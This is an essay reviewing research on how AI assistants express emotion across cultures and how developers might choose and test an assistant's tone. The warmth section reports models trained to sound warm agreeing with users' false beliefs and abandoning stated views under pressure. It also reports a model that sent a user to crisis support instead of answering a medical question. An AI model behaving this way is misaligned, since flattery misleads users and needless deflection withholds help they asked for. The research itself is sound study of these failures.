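Models don't match Americans' emotional tone on political subjects either. USC Viterbi's *Not Feeling It* (2024) describes how Zihao He and colleagues compared the output of 36 models with social media posts about abortion and COVID-19 masks. People who hold the same position can express different emotions. For example, one supporter of masks might praise those who wear them, while another grieves for the dead. The models' mix of emotions differed significantly from that of posts from across the political spectrum,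 and it leaned liberal even when the researchers told the models to write as conservatives. So even if the models' tone did resemble that of some Americans, calling it "American" would be too broad.

In ordinary conversation, models are also more positive than people who write in English. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared chats between models with two collections of human chats in English. The models' messages were significantly more positive, except that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, did not differ from people in one of the two collections.

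Together, these results fit a norm that belongs to no national group better than they fit an American one. But the people in these studies were mostly students, online survey participants and ordinary chatters. Nobody has compared the models with service workers such as receptionists and call-centre staff, whose jobs are closer to an assistant's. OpenAI told its early raters to judge replies as those of a customer assistant. American service workers may well be more cheerful on the job than Americans are in private. If assistants turned out to sound like them, the norm would be American after all, but specific to service work.

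A norm that matches no group can still be closer to some groups than to others. If assistants are more positive than Americans, and Americans prefer pleasant feelings to unpleasant ones more strongly than East Asians do, then assistants are further from East Asians than from Americans in this respect. Models also favor closeness over pride, which puts them nearer to Latin Americans on that choice. How foreign an assistant sounds may therefore depend on whether it is cheering someone up or praising them.

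## Ways to fit the register to the user, and the objections

Current models' registers don't closely match those of any national group, but a developer still has to pick a default. The developer could match each user's culture, give the assistant the same character everywhere, or keep it restrained until the user asks for more.

### Three possible defaults

The argument for matching the user's culture is that the same flat sentence might sound cold to one user and composed to another, as the hiring experiment suggested, so sending it to both isn't really equal treatment. A receptionist who moves from Dallas to Osaka adjusts their manner for the same reason.

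However, culture tells a developer very little about any one person. When two equally large groups differ by d standard deviations, group membership accounts for this share of the variation between people:

d² / (d² + 4)

European Americans and East Asians differ in how much they want to feel excitement (d = 0.32), but only 2.5% of the variance is between the groups, and the other 97.5% is within them. A wrong guess based on someone's nationality may also offend them more than a default that doesn't suit them.

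Using one character everywhere makes the assistant predictable. Two colleagues in different countries who tell it the same bad news get the same sympathy, and neither has to wonder what it has assumed about them. The developer also has fewer versions to test. But the company has to choose that character, and it could easily mistake its own staff's idea of a pleasant manner for a universal one. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, nearly nine in ten Chinese respondents wanted an AI that behaves differently across situations. Defenders can reply that a steady character allows for different tones, since the same person speaks differently at a wedding and at a funeral. That is true, but then a steady character settles only the assistant's values, and the developer still has to decide its register.

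Some direct evidence favours restraint. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found in 2025 that readers prefer less human-like output in many settings. Few people who described their ideal AI in the PRISM dataset asked for human-like behaviour. A restrained default also spares users who dislike gushing from having to read it before they can ask for less, and users who want more feeling can still ask for it.

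But restraint is a cultural choice too. The Americans who marked down the unemotional job applicant did not see his manner as neutral, and many ChatGPT users complained when GPT-5 seemed cold. Asking for warmth isn't always easy, so the people who most want it might not get it. Someone whose father has just died is unlikely to start by adjusting the settings, and asking for sympathy may feel improper where people dislike imposing on others.

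A quiet but warm default looks safer to me than an excited or unemotional one, because it avoids the most common complaints about both.

 It would still suit many people badly, so it matters how easily the assistant can move away from it.

### Guessing from language or location

The simplest way to adapt is to guess the user's culture from the language of the message or the country of the internet connection. The software looks up a profile of that culture and instructs the model to use the matching register. This takes no effort from the user and works from the first message, which no other method can do.

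Language is a poor clue to culture, though. People write Spanish in Mexico City, Madrid and Miami, and English in Lagos, Manila and Manchester. Even British and American students differed by a full point in how often they reported expressing positive emotions. Prompting a model in a language also doesn't reliably improve how it portrays that language's speakers. When the models playing Latin Americans in *Expressing Social Emotions* did better in English than in Spanish, most of the gain came from better reproducing how strongly Latin Americans favour closeness over pride and how expressive they are overall. The models had evidently learned something about both patterns, but prompts in Spanish did not bring it out.

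Location has similar problems. A Korean engineer who lives in Berlin and writes in English gives the software three clues that point to three profiles. Migrants may fit none of them, just as the Chinese American students in the 2006 research matched neither European Americans nor Hong Kong Chinese. A bilingual person may use English at work and Spanish at home, in which case the language reveals more about the setting than about the person's nationality.

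A wrong guess about what users prefer can also go unnoticed because the company only collects feedback on replies that fit the guess. If Japanese users only ever receive calm replies, their feedback can show which calm reply they like best, but not whether they would have preferred a lively one. The company may then take their approval as proof that the profile was right.

### Cultural prompts and *Whose Norms?*

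A cultural prompt tells the model the user's culture, for example: "The user is from Mexico. Congratulate and console them as people there would." The model then has to recall the local norms, judge whether they apply and express them in its reply. Most experiments have tested role-play instead.

In *Expressing Social Emotions*, making the models' answers more random improved the match with people for only one of six models. All six also exaggerated how much people express pleasant engaging emotions, such as closeness, compared with unpleasant ones, such as guilt. If assistants do the same, a cultural prompt could produce plenty of friendliness but too little contrition when an apology is due.

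A prompt about culture can also conflict with what the user wants. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) took etiquette customs from two databases and had GPT-4o write a plausible personal preference that conflicted with each one. At a dinner in India, for instance, the custom is to wait for the host, but a guest would rather start eating while the food is hot. The researchers then tested whether six models would follow the custom or allow the preference.

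Llama and GPT-5.4 mini allowed the preference most often. Mistral almost always followed the custom, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. On average, the models were more likely to allow preferences in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. A guest with the same wish might therefore get permission in Manchester and a reminder of local custom in Mumbai. Cultural matching can entrench a stereotype in this way, by treating some people as individuals and others as representatives of their country.

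Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. People agreed with each other least about scenes set in their own country. Perhaps they know how often their compatriots bend the rules but assume that people elsewhere follow theirs more closely. If so, a cultural profile written by outsiders could easily be too strict.

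Telling the models a participant's country, age and gender had mixed effects. The researchers compared the share of people who allowed a preference with the share of model answers that did so. With these details, the average gap shrank from 28 to 22 percentage points for OLMo and from 19 to 15 for Qwen, but grew from 9 to 13 for DeepSeek. The models were also poor at identifying which customs people disagree about. Even the best model's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.24 with people's.

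The study used only English and offered only two options, so it can't show how well models negotiate or how they choose a tone. It still suggests that developers need to decide which instruction takes priority. A user's stated preference seems a better guide than a norm guessed from their country, except when the writing is meant for someone else. If a user in Texas wants a condolence note for a colleague in Seoul, the colleague's norms matter more than the user's taste, and the prompt should describe their relationship as well as the country.

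### Settings for tone

Settings let users choose the register themselves. In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT preset personalities, including Professional, Friendly, Efficient and Cynical, and then added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. Anthropic introduced preset styles for Claude in 2024, including Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and let users create their own from writing samples.

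Separate controls are more useful than a single choice between formal and friendly. Someone who wants a warm but calm assistant can turn warmth up and enthusiasm down, two settings that roughly correspond to valence and arousal.

However, a setting such as "less enthusiastic" is relative to the default, so it could give a different result after an update, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's everyday tone five times in the first five months of 2026. The same setting also applies whether the user is asking about tax forms or a divorce. And people may not know what they want in the abstract, as the PRISM ratings suggested. A company could instead show new users a few replies to good news, bad news and a work question, and let them pick the reply they prefer for each.

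### Learning from the individual

An assistant can also start from a default register and adjust it to the user. It stores an estimate of the user's taste, uses it to shape the next reply, and updates it when, for example, the user makes a direct request ("drop the exclamation marks"), chooses between two replies, or edits a draft.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this could make a cultural guess unnecessary. Let μ be the average taste in the user's group, and let x̄ be the average of n pieces of evidence about the user. If the error in each piece varies as much as people within the group do, the best estimate of the user's taste is

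(μ + n × x̄) / (1 + n)

Suppose two users give identical feedback, but their groups differ by 0.32 standard deviations. The system's estimates for them start 0.32 apart, and the gap falls to 0.16 after one piece of feedback and about 0.06 after four. Real feedback may be much noisier, in which case the gap would shrink more slowly. Culture is therefore most useful at the first message and becomes less useful with each later one.

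Developers can build the same idea into training. Borah and colleagues mention research on reward models that take account of a user's profile or history. The score r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u is the user or a group of users, so the same reply can score highly for one person and poorly for another.

The earlier example, in which 80% of people lean towards the excited reply and 20% towards the calm one, shows what this could achieve. The table gives the chance, after training with β = 0.1, that someone receives the reply they would have picked.

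| | One reward model for everyone | One reward model per group |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 64% | 65% |
| Group 2 | 36% | 65% |
| Everyone | 59% | 65% |

The minority gains a great deal and the majority loses nothing, but each group's model now collapses into one register. Group 2's model gives the excited reply only 0.2% of the time, so any members who consistently want it almost never get it. A reward model for each person would solve this, but few people supply enough comparisons to train one. Developers could pool data from users with similar tastes, which would at least group people by preference rather than location.

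A more serious drawback of learning from approval is that an assistant could learn to take the user's side. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* with 2,405 participants, which found that people preferred validating replies from an AI, but that the validation changed how they judged their own responsibility and whether they intended to repair relationships. An assistant should learn only tone from approval, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the tone or the agreement.

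### Steering internal features

Developers can also change a model's register by intervening in its internal activity. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* describes a method with four steps:

1. For each of 26 emotions, collect up to ten closely related words, such as "joyful" for joy.
2. Feed the words to the model and use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's activity into more interpretable features, to find which features they activate.
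3. Keep the features most specific to the emotion. For fear, this left 45 of 986.
4. Combine them into a *steering vector* and add it to the model's activity while it processes a prompt. A number called the steering factor sets the strength.

The researchers had small versions of Gemma and Llama write a sentence about each of 400 neutral words, and increased the steering factor from 0 to 20. A separate program scored the emotion in each sentence, and its score for the intended emotion rose with the steering factor for all six basic emotions tested.

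In principle, this would let a developer raise or lower excitement in small steps. However, the test included only one clearly pleasant emotion, joy, so it did not compare excitement with calm. The model's features also predicted people's arousal ratings less accurately than their valence ratings, and arousal is what a developer would most need to control.

The study's own examples raise doubts about whether steering leaves the content unchanged. Asked to describe a deeply moving painting, the unsteered model praised it, but the model steered towards anger called it "an insult". Asked what a hungry diner most wants to do with a steak, the unsteered model answered that it was to bite into it. Steered towards calm, the model described already eating the steak in peace, which doesn't answer the question. These are creative prompts, where feeling and content are hard to separate. Before using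 the method in an assistant, a developer would need to check that a calmer reply still gives the right registration deadline. Steering also doesn't settle which register a user should get.

### Expressive speech

A spoken assistant can say "Congratulations" excitedly or calmly by changing its pitch, volume and speed. Developers can therefore adapt the register through the voice as well as the wording, though they may also misjudge which voice suits the user.

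Su, Watanabe and Lee warn in *Enabling Internationalization of Affective Speech Technology using LLMs* that speech models may overuse high-arousal delivery in cultures that value calm. This overuse can reinforce itself if developers train new models on the synthetic speech, or use models with the same bias to judge it. The warning relies partly on older findings that East Asians value calm more than Americans do. The 2025 meta-analysis did not support those findings, so the direction of the mismatch is less certain than the paper suggests.

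Speech models can also misread the user. Su and colleagues warn, for example, that a model might mistake a reserved voice for indifference or the pitch changes of a tonal language for excitement. It might also mistake *aizuchi*, the short sounds Japanese listeners make to show attention, for approval. An assistant that copied the user's apparent mood would respond to a feeling the user never expressed. The five large emotion datasets they list contain about 555 hours of English and 147 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin, and nothing in any other language.

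They propose giving speech models explicit cultural controls and having listeners from the relevant culture judge the results. They did not test either proposal, and cultural controls for speech would face the same objections as cultural prompts for text.

### Whether warmth makes assistants less accurate

Even a register that suits the user perfectly could have a drawback. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite replies from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on factual questions, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

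Training for warmth raised the error rate on the original questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points, which is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the article's abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. If people in some cultures particularly want closeness when something bad has happened, an assistant trained this way to provide it would be least reliable when they most wanted its support.

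As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the additional training, caused the drop in accuracy. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. A warm tone setting could therefore reduce accuracy too, if companies implement it as an instruction in the prompt.

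Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm rewrites and once with the original replies. On average across the models, training on the original replies lowered scores by 7 percentage points on factual questions, 7 on common falsehoods and 5 on medical questions, compared with 7, 6 and 5 for the warm rewrites. So in these models the extra training caused the decline, whether or not the replies were warm.

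Both results may be right. The cold control used larger models and about a tenth as many conversations, and small models may lose more from extra training of any kind. Shi and colleagues then built a second training set that matched the tests more closely, and this greatly reduced the damage. One version used a warm tone in every reply, while the other varied the tone by task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user invited flattery, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. The table shows how often the models stayed honest under pressure to contradict what they had otherwise indicated they believed.

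| Model | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone fitted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Using a warm tone for every task reduced honesty in all three models, even with well-matched training data. The test had only 125 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Fitting the tone to the task did better in every case, but it did not eliminate sycophancy. On a separate test, Llama avoided agreeing with the user only 10% of the time after this training, up from 4%.

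Attention to feelings can also interfere with answering the question. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Warm training may also make models less safe. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that it makes harmful content easier to elicit, although Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in how often models refused harmful requests.

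None of these studies separated warmth from excitement. The warm rewrites by Ibrahim and colleagues used empathy, informal language and validation, and validation is close to agreement. A calm reply that validates everything might do much more harm than a lively one that corrects the user. Until someone tests warmth and excitement separately, the evidence is a better argument against validating by default than against showing feeling.

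### When people prefer the wrong advice

Local expectations can apply to what an answer says as well as to its tone. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied such expectations among 200 adults on a large campus in Bangalore, India, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics and injections that medical guidelines advise against.

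The first 100 participants read pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots asked similar questions and made the same diagnosis, but one followed the guidelines, for example by recommending rest and fluids for the cold, and the other recommended the locally familiar treatment, such as antibiotics. Of the participants, 54% mostly chose the familiar but wrong advice. That is a large share, but too close to an even split to show that a majority prefers it. Participants with a degree tended to choose the correct advice, while those with less education tended to choose the wrong advice.

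Some participants judged the chatbots' manner by the same standard. They thought brief, firm instructions sounded like a real doctor's, while a list of options seemed less serious. One called the chatbot that recommended the familiar treatment "more empathetic", although the researchers had designed the two to differ only in their recommendations. People may find advice warmer when they already agree with it, which is another reason not to treat ratings of warmth as evidence about tone.

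Another 100 participants compared the familiar advice with the correct advice plus a short explanation. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and a cold isn't one. This time 85% of participants chose the correct advice most of the time. The researchers did not keep the two messages equally long, and some participants still preferred the shorter one. But the result suggests that an assistant can acknowledge what people expect without giving them the wrong treatment. It could also adopt the brief, firm manner that some of these users associated with doctors, as long as the advice stays correct.

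### Legal limits

Law can also limit how far an assistant may go to meet its users' emotional wishes. In April 2026, five Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, published rules on human-like AI services, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' note *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

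China's rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). Providers must remind users to take stock after more than two hours of continuous use, show pop-up messages when they detect signs of dependence, and intervene when someone is in extreme distress. According to a Hong Kong news report, 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), the rules ban content that panders excessively to users, encourages emotional dependence or damages their real relationships. They also bar virtual partners and relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

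The rules exempt customer service, work and study tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. A study assistant that writes an excited "You PASSED!!!" would therefore probably be exempt, while a general assistant that asks every night about the user's divorce might be covered. The reported provisions concern dependence and flattery, and none limits excitement or requires calm.

Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that China is the latest of several jurisdictions to regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.

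China's rules also complicate matching an assistant to a country's norms. Most Chinese respondents in the survey by Ge and colleagues wanted a personal connection with AI, but their government has now restricted services that foster emotional dependence. A developer who wants to follow "Chinese norms" therefore has to balance what many users say they want against what the state allows.

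## How to test whether a register is appropriate

A developer who has chosen a default, a cultural profile or a tone setting needs to test whether the resulting register suits the people who receive it. A register can suit someone in at least four ways, each of which needs its own measurement.

| Target | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate liking | Which reply do users like best on first reading? | Ratings or choices straight after reading |
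| Propriety | Which reply do they think an assistant should give? | Ratings of how fitting each reply is for a stated role |
| Lasting choice | Which register do they keep? | The setting people use after weeks of being free to switch |
| Benefit | Which reply leaves them better off? | Outcomes, such as remembering advice or acting on it |

Suppose a woman writes, "I've had a lump in my neck for three weeks. It's probably nothing, right?" Four replies, each in a different tone, tell her that most such lumps are harmless but that a doctor should examine hers this week. She likes the cheerful reply best because it is a relief to read. When asked which tone is proper for medical advice, she picks the formal one. After months with the assistant, she has settled on a calm, friendly setting, but only the grave reply would get her to book the appointment.

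This case is made up, but the Bangalore study found a similar conflict about content. About half of its first participants mostly preferred the wrong treatment. Preference data mostly record immediate liking, so an assistant can do well in training and badly on the other three targets.

Which target matters most depends on the message. For a medical worry, it should probably be benefit, though someone has to decide what counts as a benefit, and a good night's sleep might be one. The tone of a reply to "I passed my exam" matters much less, so it seems reasonable to use the tone people like.

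For any one target, a simple measure of how badly a default fits someone is the *shortfall*:

shortfall = (rating of the person's favourite register) − (rating of the default)

Someone who rates the calm reply 6, the default 5 and the excited reply 4 has a shortfall of 1, because they rate their favourite one point above the default. If the default is the favourite, the shortfall is 0. The default suits a group well if few of its members have a large shortfall, and it favours groups with smaller shortfalls over groups with larger ones. Chance would inflate this measure, because a person who rates at random will usually rate some alternative above the default. To avoid this, researchers can identify each person's favourite register from half of the messages and calculate the shortfall from the other half.

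### What existing tests measure

Most multilingual tests of emotion measure whether a model can tell what someone feels. For *CULEMO*, Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 400 questions about everyday events and asked at least five native speakers in each of six countries which emotion they would feel. Models had to predict the most common answer. Joy is the only pleasant emotion among the six possible answers, so the test can't distinguish elation from quiet contentment.

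The German results also show that a good score can mean little. The most common German answer was "neutral" for 87% of the questions, including one about getting into medical school, for which the other five countries answered "joy". A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore score 87% in German, while the best model scored 72%. Perhaps the German annotators chose "neutral" for anything short of a strong emotion.

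*Tears or Cheers?* has 14 emotions, including contentment and relief, so it can detect a leaning towards high arousal. It can't show how often cultures differ, because it includes only situations for which AI models predicted different emotions in different languages. It also classes awe and desire as low-arousal, which is debatable. Turdubaeva and Lee used seven emotions, of which only joy is pleasant.

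A few tests examine replies. FACET, by Lv and colleagues, includes a score for how well a reply matches the user's emotion. *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) compared English and Ukrainian replies to people who were stressed, panicking, lonely, tense or displaced from their homes. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) tested whether models validate feelings in English and Japanese.

| Test | Languages | What it measures | What it leaves unmeasured |
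|---|---|---|---|
| Belay and colleagues | 6 | The emotion people would feel | Arousal, and any reply |
| *Tears or Cheers?* | 7 | The emotion people would feel | Any reply |
| Turdubaeva and Lee | English, mostly translated | The emotion an event caused | Excitement against calm, and any reply |
| Lv and colleagues | Chinese, English | Recognition of emotions, and quality of conversation | Whether tone or content made a reply better |
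| Chorna | English, Ukrainian | Empathy, naturalness and cultural fit of replies | Good news, and differences among Ukrainians |
| *I Understand How You Feel* | English, Japanese | Acknowledgement of feelings, warmth, respect | Arousal, and how much validation users want |

The models tested in *I Understand How You Feel* did better in English than in Japanese, especially at acknowledging feelings. The paper suggests that Japanese indirectness may partly explain the gap. If so, a reply that Japanese readers find considerate could lose points under a scoring guide that rewards explicit acknowledgement.

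None of these tests changes a reply's register while keeping its content fixed, so they don't isolate the effect of register, which a developer needs to know when choosing a default.

### A test that changes only the register

1. Native speakers in each country write four messages of each of five kinds: good news, grief, a complaint, a work task and a medical worry.
2. The assistant answers all 20 messages, with no instructions about tone.
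3. Native-speaking writers turn each answer into excited, calm and neutral versions, keeping the facts, the advice and the approximate length. They also lightly paraphrase the original, so that it isn't the only text written entirely by a machine.
4. People from several countries, and from several groups within each, rate the four versions without knowing which one is the default.
5. Researchers calculate the shortfall for every group.

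It matters who writes the test messages, because messages from a model may already have the model's tone and leave out things people would actually write. Chorna had GPT-4o generate the 500 prompts for SPLIT, and a native speaker checked 15% of them. It also matters to use several messages of each kind. With only one message about grief, nobody could tell whether people were reacting to grief in general or to that particular death.

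The versions need to vary with the kind of message. An excited reply to a bereavement would be badly out of place. The versions for that message should include one that dwells on the loss and one that offers hope, because Americans and Germans differed over sympathy cards of these two types. For a complaint, one version could share the user's indignation and another could stay composed.

Raters should also mark the words that influenced them. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities did this for AI-generated illustrated stories about living with diabetes, then explained their disagreements in focus groups. Dialect and forms of address, among other things, made a story feel right or wrong. In a test of register, these annotations could show whether a low rating came from the exclamation marks or from an overfamiliar pronoun.

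Because display rules depend so much on the relationship, researchers should vary the assistant's role. They could randomly assign raters to be told that the replies come from a companion app, a clinic or a company's help desk. If the ratings vary more by role than by country, developers should set the register by role.

These ratings measure how much people like a register at first and how proper they find it. To learn which register people choose over time, researchers could give them an assistant with an easy tone switch for six weeks. Many people never change a setting, so half should start with the excited register and half with the calm one. If most people in both groups end up using the calm register, that shows they prefer it and aren't just keeping the default. To learn which register helps people more, researchers could assign registers at random and check later what people remember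 and whether they followed the advice, as the physician studies did.

### Translation, rating habits and disagreement

Researchers who want to use the same replies in several countries have to check that translation preserves the register. In *back-translation*, one translator puts the excited and calm replies into Japanese, and another, who hasn't seen the originals, translates them back. Readers then score the original and back-translated replies for arousal. If the excited and calm replies were 4 points apart before translation and are only 1.5 points apart afterwards, much of the difference has been lost.

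Belay and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the machine translations from English to Chinese failed to preserve the original emotion adequately. Back-translation can miss such problems, because the second translator may restore a tone that the Japanese text lacked, and markers of respect may disappear in the English. Japanese readers should therefore also score the Japanese text directly.

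Readers of a translated reply may find it more excited than American readers find the English original, even if the translation is good. Researchers then have to choose whether to match the wording or the perceived excitement across the two groups. Matching the wording shows how people would react to an assistant that simply translates its default replies, while matching the perceived excitement shows how much excitement they want.

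Rating habits also differ between groups. The shortfall compares two ratings by the same person, so a habit of rating everything highly mostly cancels out, but a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale makes every shortfall smaller. Ipsatized scores correct for this but can erase real differences, so it is better to also have people choose between pairs of replies. Researchers can also include a few replies that everyone should dislike, such as congratulations on a death. If a group gives even these a middling score, researchers should be cautious about its other ratings too.

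Averages and majority votes can hide that a default works badly for some people. Suppose everyone in one group rates the default 4 out of 7, while in another group half rate it 1 and half rate it 7. Both groups average 4, but half of the second group strongly dislike the default. *Expressing Social Emotions* compares whole distributions using the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, the distance is 3 points. Belay and colleagues acknowledge that their majority votes exclude minority views.

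Pooling countries can hide even more. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five Chinese annotators rate images of food, fashion and architecture. In one example, convenience-store food suggests low quality to Americans and fresh, reliable meals to Chinese people. The annotators agreed well within each country, but the two countries' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12, so a single average could describe neither group. The researchers had looked for images that would divide the two countries, so this result doesn't show how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

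### Measuring arousal in text

Researchers also need to confirm that the excited replies really are more excited than the calm ones. The cheapest method is a word list. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, describes one called NRC-VAD, which gives arousal scores for about 20,000 English words and includes automatic translations into over 100 languages. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) used it to score posts on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo:

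arousal of a text = sum over its words of (share of the text) × (word's score − 0.5)

If one word in a ten-word reply scores 0.9 and the others score 0.5, the reply's arousal is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. This method ignores capitals and punctuation, so "You PASSED!!!" gets the same score as "You passed." Very pleasant words usually have high arousal scores, so the method also tends to score warmth as excitement. A quiet reply that contains "wonderful" could seem livelier than it is.

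Classifiers trained on texts that people have rated can take context and punctuation into account. *Quantifying Valence and Arousal in Text with Multilingual Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) trained such classifiers on 128,987 words and short texts in 13 languages, and found arousal harder to predict than valence. Arousal was still harder to predict in *LogSigma at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), where correlations with human ratings were on average 0.29 lower for arousal than for valence across 15 datasets of reviews and opinions.

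People also agree less about arousal than about valence. *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020) compared two sets of human ratings for 1,032 English words and found a correlation of .95 for valence but only .76 for arousal. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), which describes the competition that LogSigma entered, used five native speakers per language, but its organizers warn that people in different cultures may interpret arousal differently. They recommend testing for measurement invariance, and most scales in the ideal-affect research failed the strong form of that test.

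Human coders are the best choice for the test proposed here, because five native speakers scoring 80 replies make only 400 judgements per language. A classifier makes more sense for monitoring millions of live replies, once people have checked its scores in each language.

### How many people to ask

For a comparison of two equally large groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is

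n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference). For d = 0.32, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.1024, or about 153 people per group. Smaller differences require far more people.

| Difference | Cohen's d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
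| Wanting calm, European Americans and East Asians | 0.15 | 697 |
| Wanting excitement, European Americans and East Asians | 0.32 | 153 |
| Judging excited and calm Facebook profiles, European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese | 0.55 | 52 |
| Wanting excitement, South Koreans and Japanese | 0.85 | 22 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the difference in how people rate an assistant's replies, so 0.32 is a cautious guess. A study of five countries, each with younger and older women and men, would need 20 groups of 153, or 3,060 people. Comparing every pair of countries means ten comparisons, and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% would raise the number needed to about 260 people per country. The four groups in each country already provide 612.

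Questions about roles require more participants. Suppose researchers want to know whether the gap between two countries is 0.32 larger for a companion app than for a help desk. If each person sees only one role, the researchers need about 306 people in each of the four combinations of country and role, which is four times the total for the simple comparison.

Finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that the groups agree. With 153 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.22 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be consistent with a small difference. A study with five raters in each of two countries can show what those ten people think, but it could reliably detect a difference between the two populations only if that difference were around two standard deviations or more.

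### Can an AI model do the rating?

Surveying thousands of people is slow and expensive, so developers often use AI models as judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used them in languages other than English, and found inconsistent results, too much trust in the judges and frequent reliance on a single judge. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Fu and Liu tested five judges in 25 languages in 2025. Agreement averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was even lower for languages with little training data.

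How well AI judges match people depends on the community. Ochieng and colleagues compared five judges' scores for the illustrated stories with local people's scores. The correlations were strong for Luo stories from Kenya (.82 to .89) and Hausa stories from Nigeria (.67 to .80), but no judge reliably matched the AmaXhosa participants in South Africa. For Xichangana stories from Mozambique, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale. A developer who checked the judges only in Kenya would have trusted them too much in South Africa and Mozambique.

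Chorna's study deals more directly with an assistant's tone. Three AI judges and one native Ukrainian speaker scored 300 replies. The AI judges' average scores correlated with the person's at .20 for empathy, .15 for naturalness and −.10 for cultural fit (the last not statistically significant). The person rated Gemini's cultural fit much lower in Ukrainian than in English (2.5 against 3.7 out of 5), while the AI judges' scores were higher in Ukrainian (3.3 against 2.6). With only one human rater, some of the disagreement may reflect that person's taste.

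A judge's leniency can also look like a cultural preference. Six AI judges in the study by Lee and colleagues came closer to the Chinese ratings than to the American ones, with average errors of 1.03 and 1.37 points on a five-point scale. Leniency could explain this, because the judges rarely gave a score of 1 or 2 and the Chinese annotators were the more lenient group on many of the disputed images. Asking the judges to rate as Americans helped only a little, and showing them examples of human ratings did not fix the problem. The study tested images, but a judge that gives nearly everything a good score would do the same for nearly any tone.

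Some AI judges may also favour particular emotions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists *sentiment bias*, a preference for positive or negative emotional expression, among their known faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including this one, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several of them.

Testing an assistant with a judge that has the same register is circular. If similar preference data trained both, the judge may rate highly the same habits the test is meant to check. Using another company's model as the judge only partly solves this, because companies train models on each other's output and different models often give the same advice.

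Researchers can detect the problem by comparing the judge's scores with people's separately for each register. Suppose people in Osaka give calm replies an average of 5.5 and excited ones 4.5, while the judge gives both 6. The judge overrates calm replies by 0.5 points and excited ones by 1.5. The shared 0.5 points don't affect the comparison between registers, but the extra point for excited replies hides people's preference for calm ones. An overall correlation between the judge's scores and people's might not reveal this.

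AI judges may be more useful for describing replies than for choosing between them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. After excluding two badly biased judges and any inconsistent answers, the researchers found that when two judges disagreed about which reply was better, they still agreed on 86% of the comparisons of individual qualities. The judges weighted the qualities differently. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

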